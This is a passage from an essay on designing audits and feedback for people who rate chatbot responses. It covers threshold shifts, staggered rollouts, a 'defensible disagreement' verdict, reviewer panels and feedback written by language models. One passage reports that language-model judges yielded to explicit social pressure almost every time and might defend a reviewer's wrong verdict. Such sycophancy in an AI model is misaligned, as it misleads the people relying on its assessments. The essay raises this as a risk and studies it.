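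Researchers who look at only one kind of item can easily mistake a shift in threshold for learning. Online games that teach people to spot misinformation, such as *Bad News*, had appeared to work because players trusted fake headlines less. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five studies and found that players had become more likely to call all news false, without getting better at telling true from fake. However, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos did improve people's ability to tell true news from fake.

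Adding feedback to the game seems to help. In the first experiment in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger et al., 2024), 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated headlines. Half of them, chosen at random, got feedback on their ratings. A week later, the feedback group trusted misinformation less and real news more than the others did. Greater suspicion alone would have lowered their trust in both.

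### How far the labels spread

Right answers aren't necessary for tracking how spread out the labels are. At regular intervals, the company gives the same mix of comparisons to several raters and records three things: the share of ties, the share of labels at either end of the scale, and how much raters differ on the same comparison. The mix has to stay constant because closely matched responses produce more ties whether or not anyone is afraid. These are the changes one would expect:

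| If feedback causes | Ties | Labels at the ends of the scale | Differences between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | More | Fewer | Smaller |
| Conformity | Little change | Little change | Smaller, even on matters of taste |
| Better fact-checking | Little change | Little change | Smaller mainly where there are factual errors |

Differences between raters' labels partly reflect each rater's own inconsistency. To separate this inconsistency from lasting differences between raters, the company can repeat comparisons, as Liu and colleagues recommend for measuring care, and space the repeats weeks apart. Half the average squared difference between a rater's two labels for the same comparison is an estimate of the variance due to inconsistency. Suppose labels on a scale from −3 to +3 have an average variance of 1.5 across raters, with 0.6 due to inconsistency and 0.9 due to lasting differences.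 If the total falls to 0.9 after feedback and inconsistency falls to 0.5, lasting differences have fallen to 0.4, so the raters agree much more with each other but are only slightly more consistent individually.

Lasting differences between raters can also come from how they interpret a word, rather than from taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency check, even if another rater takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Feedback that explains what the company means by "helpful" would reduce the disagreement without changing anyone's taste.

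Spread can change while agreement stays the same. In Wildman's study, the variance in how much disruptive behavior students recorded was 0.039 with a single trainer and 0.068 without one, although average agreement was equal. A narrower spread isn't necessarily a loss, since ratings in Leder and colleagues' feedback group varied less after a week but were also more accurate. Participants in that experiment received praise only for ratings near the correct end of the scale, which may have taught them to give extreme answers. A preference project that rewarded strong labels could get fewer ties in the same way, even if its raters were no less afraid.

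### Starting feedback at different times

In the measurements so far, apparent learning could still be due to the removal of weak raters or a change in the work itself. A staggered rollout addresses both problems. The company randomly divides its raters into groups, starts feedback for one group at a time, and gives everyone the same hidden test items each month. The groups still waiting for feedback show what would have happened without it.

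The numbers in this invented example are the percentage of factual errors each group caught, counting everyone originally in the group, including raters the company would have removed.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from month 2 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| Feedback from month 3 | 75 | 76 | 80 |
| Feedback from month 4 | 75 | 76 | 77 |

The first group improved by 5 points, but the group still waiting for feedback improved by 2, perhaps through practice or because the items became easier. So feedback accounts for about 3 points. If the company had looked only at raters in the first group who stayed above the removal threshold, it might have found that they caught 84 percent in month 3. It would then have attributed 7 points to feedback, though 4 of them came from leaving out the weaker raters. Once the last group starts in month 4, the company has no group without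 feedback to use for comparison.

Removed raters no longer produce labels, so the company has to plan how to keep them in the analysis. It can postpone removals until the trial ends or pay removed raters to keep labeling test items. Carrying forward their last scores is cheaper but assumes that they would never have improved. Postponing removals also takes away the threat of removal, so measuring the effect of that fear would require another random group that works under the usual removal threshold. If raters share tips in a chat room, the company should randomize whole teams, or the waiting groups will learn from the others' corrections.

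Companies don't seem to have published a rollout like this for preference raters. Such a rollout solves a problem that Leder and colleagues faced when they added feedback to the public versions of two games. They couldn't randomly assign players, so they compared people who played at different times and may have differed in other ways.

Even the controlled studies are harder to interpret because they left out some people's data. Taplin and Reid dropped six trainees, a quarter of the original group, who failed to master the coding rules, so their results describe only the people who passed. Wolfe's main analysis left out pairs of batches in which someone did little better than guessing. When he put them back, people who got feedback were still more reluctant to report melanomas when melanomas were rare, so leaving out weak performers can't explain the shift.

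## Designing feedback that limits the side effects

If a company finds that its raters agree more with reviewers but judge no better, it can change its audits. Researchers have tested some of the changes below in other kinds of work but have only argued for the rest. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on people who compare chatbot responses for a living.

### A third verdict

Most audits let the reviewer call a label right or wrong. A third verdict, "defensible disagreement", would cover labels that the reviewer wouldn't have chosen but can't fault, and it wouldn't count against the rater. To mark a label wrong, the reviewer would have to name a checkable fact or a written guideline that the rater missed.

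This gives raters less reason to predict the reviewer. In the earlier model, a rater who saw a 60 percent chance that the reviewer would disagree with her switched when 0.2a was greater than h, where a is the audit rate times the cost of a miss and h is the value of her own view. If reviewers accept a share q of such disagreements as defensible, she switches only when

0.2a(1 − q) > h.

If a is $1 and h is 10 cents, accepting three-quarters of these disagreements means she saves only 5 cents by switching, instead of 20. That is less than h, so she gives her own view.

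Raters also have less reason to mark a tie just to be safe, and fewer people with unusual tastes lose their jobs. In the earlier example of 100 raters, one round of removals cut the minority who liked concise answers from 30 percent of the pool to 9 percent. The minority would fall only to about 28 percent if every rater made real errors on 10 percent of labels, all other disagreements were about taste, and reviewers accepted three-quarters of the disagreements about taste.

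But careless raters also benefit. Someone who flips a coin between A and B normally agrees with the reviewer half the time, but would score 75 percent if reviewers accepted either answer on half the comparisons. The company would still need gold items with clear answers to catch this person. Some labels also reflect no real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, so reviewers will sometimes accept a label as a matter of taste when the rater had no opinion.

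The idea has precedents but has not been tested directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and language models to build preference data, divided its human-checked labels into objective ones and subjective, potentially controversial ones. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which annotators sorted 100 tweets into ironic and not ironic, with a kappa of only 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers sharpened the definition and added an "ambiguous" label. Two experts then labeled the full dataset with a kappa of 0.92. The clearer definition and the experts' skill may explain much of that rise.

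The reviewer and rater can still discuss a difference in taste. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had online workers answer alone, chat with a partner for two minutes, and then answer again. On image labeling and transcription, the pairs did better than people who worked alone, but no better on later items they completed by themselves. Later work did improve in a nutrition task, probably because workers received expert feedback after the chat. A conversation about taste may therefore cause little lasting conformity. But one person may give in during the conversation, so the company should keep the label the rater gave beforehand.

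### One disagreement under two designs

Suppose both Berlin Wall responses have the right date. The rater picks the concise one, A, and the reviewer prefers the longer one, B. The guidelines don't mention length. The audit covers 24 of her other labels. The reviewer disagrees with four of them, two because the rater missed a factual error and two over matters of taste. The removal threshold is 80 percent.

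| | Right or wrong only | With "defensible disagreement" |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater is told | "Incorrect. B is better because it is more complete." | "No error. I preferred B because a story may hold a child's attention. The guidelines don't settle this, so your label stands." |
| What enters the dataset | "B better" | Her "A better" and the reviewer's "B better" |
| Her score | 20 out of 25 (80%), just enough to stay | 23 out of 25 (92%) |
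| What she probably does next | Picks the longer answer to a child's question | Picks the answer she thinks is better, and checks facts more carefully |

The last row is an inference from the incentives. With only two verdicts, the rater has five marks against her, three of which reflect the reviewer's taste. Adding the third verdict means that only her two factual errors lower her score.

If a written guideline called for fuller answers for children, the reviewer could mark her label wrong under either design.

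### Coaching without the threat of removal

A rater who fears losing her job has a reason to choose safe labels instead of revealing her doubts. To reduce that fear, a company can have a coach explain corrections on one sample of her labels, which never affects whether she keeps her job, and have someone else score a separate sample. But splitting 150 audited labels equally leaves only 75 for the score, which makes it less reliable, and some raters may ignore coaching that has no consequences.

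The argument for this separation comes largely from schools, where the same administrators often advise teachers and formally evaluate them. According to Brookings' *Better teacher feedback can happen outside of the evaluation process*, only one in four teachers surveyed in Boston felt that evaluation feedback had helped them improve. A randomized trial there gave administrators 15 hours of training in giving feedback. They liked it, but it had little effect on their feedback or on students' achievement. The article recommends leaving most feedback to coaches and peers, and cites evidence that low-stakes coaching can improve teaching. The Boston trial tested only training, so it doesn't show that separation works.

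Some evidence also suggests that people learn from feedback that has consequences. Hunter and Steinberg (2024), in *The Valence of Teacher Performance Feedback and Its Consequences*, found that negative feedback from evaluators likely improved teachers' performance within the school year. It may also have led some of them to move to schools with more positive feedback, though this wasn't statistically significant. Preference raters who can choose their projects might likewise leave those with strict reviewers.

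### Scoring the reasons as well as the label

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached them. Scoring raters by how often they agree with a reviewer resembles outcome accountability, with the reviewer's label standing in for the result. If the company also scores a rater's reasons, she can pass with an unusual choice that she explains well, and guessing the reviewer's label is no longer enough to pass.

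*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory studies in which process accountability led to more thorough searches for information and better-calibrated probability estimates. But participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good process. In a workplace where people do know, they can follow the accepted procedure just to look competent. A preference rater, for example, might learn to give "more accurate and complete" as the reason for every choice.

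The benefit also depends on the task. Three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgments on fairly simple tasks but had no such advantage on "configural" ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Preference rating is probably closer to the configural kind, since whether a long answer is good can depend on whether the reader is an adult or a child.

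The reasons raters give for their choices can be unreliable even when the raters are sincere. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared unfamiliar texts, and they missed 91 percent of the cases where the experimenter secretly swapped their recorded preference. If a rater can mistake the opposite choice for her own, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how she chose. Reasons also take time to write and grade, and they favor raters who write well.

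An easier change is to ask for reasons in a friendlier way. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They note that researchers haven't fully investigated the effects of such wording.

### Rotating reviewers and using panels

A rater can't easily learn one reviewer's taste if she never knows who will check her work. Suppose she faces a single reviewer who prefers long answers 90 percent of the time. If she prefers the short answer, switching her label to the long one gains her 0.8a. If the company instead picks reviewers at random from a group that prefers long answers only 60 percent of the time, switching gains her 0.2a. Rotation adds little expense, but it may give raters contradictory advice, and it doesn't correct a taste that all the reviewers share. The evidence for rotation is indirect and comes from the observers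 of children's behavior described earlier, who adjusted their coding to whichever assessor they knew was checking.

A panel of reviewers catches errors better than a single reviewer does. If each of three reviewers is right about a fact 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time. On matters of taste, however, a majority vote increases the pressure on raters to conform. Suppose 80 percent of reviewers prefer the long answer. A rater who picks the short one has a 20 percent chance that a single reviewer will agree, but only about a 10 percent chance that a majority of three will.

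The company could instead accept any label that at least one panel member chose, as long as nobody found an error. A label favoring the short answer would then pass 49 percent of the time. This takes three times as much reviewing, so it makes most sense for labels that could get someone fired.

### Balancing the examples

Raters also learn which answers usually win, as workers did in the product-search experiment. A preference project can make length a poor clue by showing raters equal numbers of examples where the shorter response won and where the longer one did. If most real corrections favor long answers, reviewers can add cases where a rater rightly chose a short one, but they shouldn't invent corrections to even out the numbers.

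The results of that experiment suggest that balance may lower individual scores even if it improves majority votes. A company that collects several labels per comparison therefore has more to gain from balance than one that mainly tracks individual scores.

### Auditing reviewers and hearing appeals

A company can audit its reviewers by asking a second reviewer to judge some of the same comparisons without seeing the first verdict. This can expose a reviewer who often marks matters of taste as errors. The sample should include labels the reviewer passed, because reviewers can also be too lenient. Hunter and Steinberg found that evaluators varied considerably and probably overstated improvement among the weakest teachers. A reviewer who has spent weeks coaching a struggling rater might also overstate that rater's improvement.

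The theory of yes men suggests that reviewers may start predicting the judgments of whoever checks them. To limit this, the company can judge reviewers mainly on whether they catch errors it has planted in responses. The Boston training trial shows that identifying a poor reviewer doesn't guarantee that the company can help that reviewer improve.

An appeal lets the rater request a check. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide it, ideally without knowing which label came from the rater. A rater who recognizes a fake quotation could choose the shorter response and send proof if the reviewer missed it. This makes specialist knowledge less risky to use and should reduce cautious labeling. Appeals take time, though, and confident people will probably file more of them.

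The closest evidence comes from ordinary performance reviews. In a field experiment in *Procedural justice and performance appraisal* (1993), employees became more satisfied with an appraisal system after it gained features meant to make it fairer, but the researcher's model of why this happened didn't fit the data. *Due-Process in Performance-Appraisal* (Taylor et al., 1995) randomly assigned employee-manager pairs to a due-process system or the existing one and studied how both sides reacted. Both experiments changed the appraisal system as a whole, so they can't show how appeals alone would affect label accuracy.

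### Openness and gaming

Honest raters learn from the reasons given in audit feedback, but those reasons also show other raters what reviewers check. After several corrections about dates, a rater who wants to save effort might check only dates.

The company can publish its standards and keep the choice of test items secret, instead of withholding its reasons. It might tell raters that any factual claim could be false, then vary the planted errors among dates, quotations, calculations and names. Checking the facts would then be the easiest way to pass. Raters may share the answers, so someone has to keep writing new items.

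Secrecy matters less for judgments of taste if raters aren't penalized for honest disagreement. Written reasons are harder to protect, because a rater who learns that detailed explanations score well can have a language model write them. Reviewers could occasionally ask raters about a particular sentence, but that takes more time for both.

### Feedback written by language models

Language models can write feedback on far more work than human reviewers can check. In the largest test, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the reports that referees wrote on papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025 (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). A system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 then sent referees private suggestions, mostly for making vague comments more specific. Referees could ignore the suggestions, which played no part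 in decisions about the papers.

Referees revised 27 percent of the reports that received the model's suggestions, compared with 9 percent in the control group. Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reports whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. They didn't know which version was which, and they preferred the new one 89 percent of the time. Average scores for the papers didn't change significantly more than in the control group, although averages could hide some scores rising and others falling. The model hadn't seen the scores and commented only on the written reports. A preference project could use a model to help raters explain their choices without telling them which response to choose.

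*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber AI Solutions uses to check work against a project's instructions. Ordinary code checks rules such as word limits, and language models check others, such as whether the tone is professional. Workers get the result in about two seconds. In a test on artificial conversations with one planted violation each, only 40 percent of the system's flags on subjective rules were correct.

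Yet during a month of real use, workers accepted and fixed 82 percent of all flags. The published figure doesn't separate the types of rule. Most flags may have concerned clear rules, or workers may also have "fixed" things that weren't wrong. Malreddy and colleagues add that practice and changes to the interface may have contributed. Workers can dismiss the subjective flags because they are so unreliable. The pop-ups in *LabelAId* could rely on much clearer rules about curb ramps and sidewalks.

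When raters get a model's feedback on matters of taste, they may learn to label as the model does. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label themes in quotations from community conversations, such as people's reasons for getting a COVID vaccine. Five people labeled each quotation. When they didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, that figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the researchers presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift.

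The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. A majority of workers found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 quotations without help and in 19 with it. With help, they felt more confident but were no faster. In a smaller study, *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), however, nine annotators found that a model's labels and explanations cut their time by at least half, and all nine called the help extremely useful. People may like such help without noticing how much it influences them.

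Schroeder and colleagues showed people suggestions before they answered, while audit feedback comes afterward, so their experiment doesn't measure what raters would carry over to later items. Still, if the same model generates the explanation for every correction, it could push raters across a whole project toward the same preferences, and rotating the human reviewers wouldn't help. Those preferences come partly from the people and guidelines that shaped the model's training. If earlier raters favored long answers, the model might steer new raters toward long answers, and their labels would then train the next model.

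Having the model check the human reviewer may not help either. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges and found that explicit social pressure made them comply almost every time. A model that sees the reviewer's verdict before it writes an explanation might defend that verdict even if it is wrong.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classified speakers' attributes from text in several languages, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had made their own first judgment. A preference project could do the same and keep the first label. That protects the current comparison, but the model's preferences can still influence how the rater labels the next one. It is safer to limit the model's comments to facts, written guidelines and unclear reasons. On the Berlin Wall comparison, the feedback could flag the date 1991 for the rater to check, but it shouldn't indicate which answer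 a twelve-year-old would rather read.
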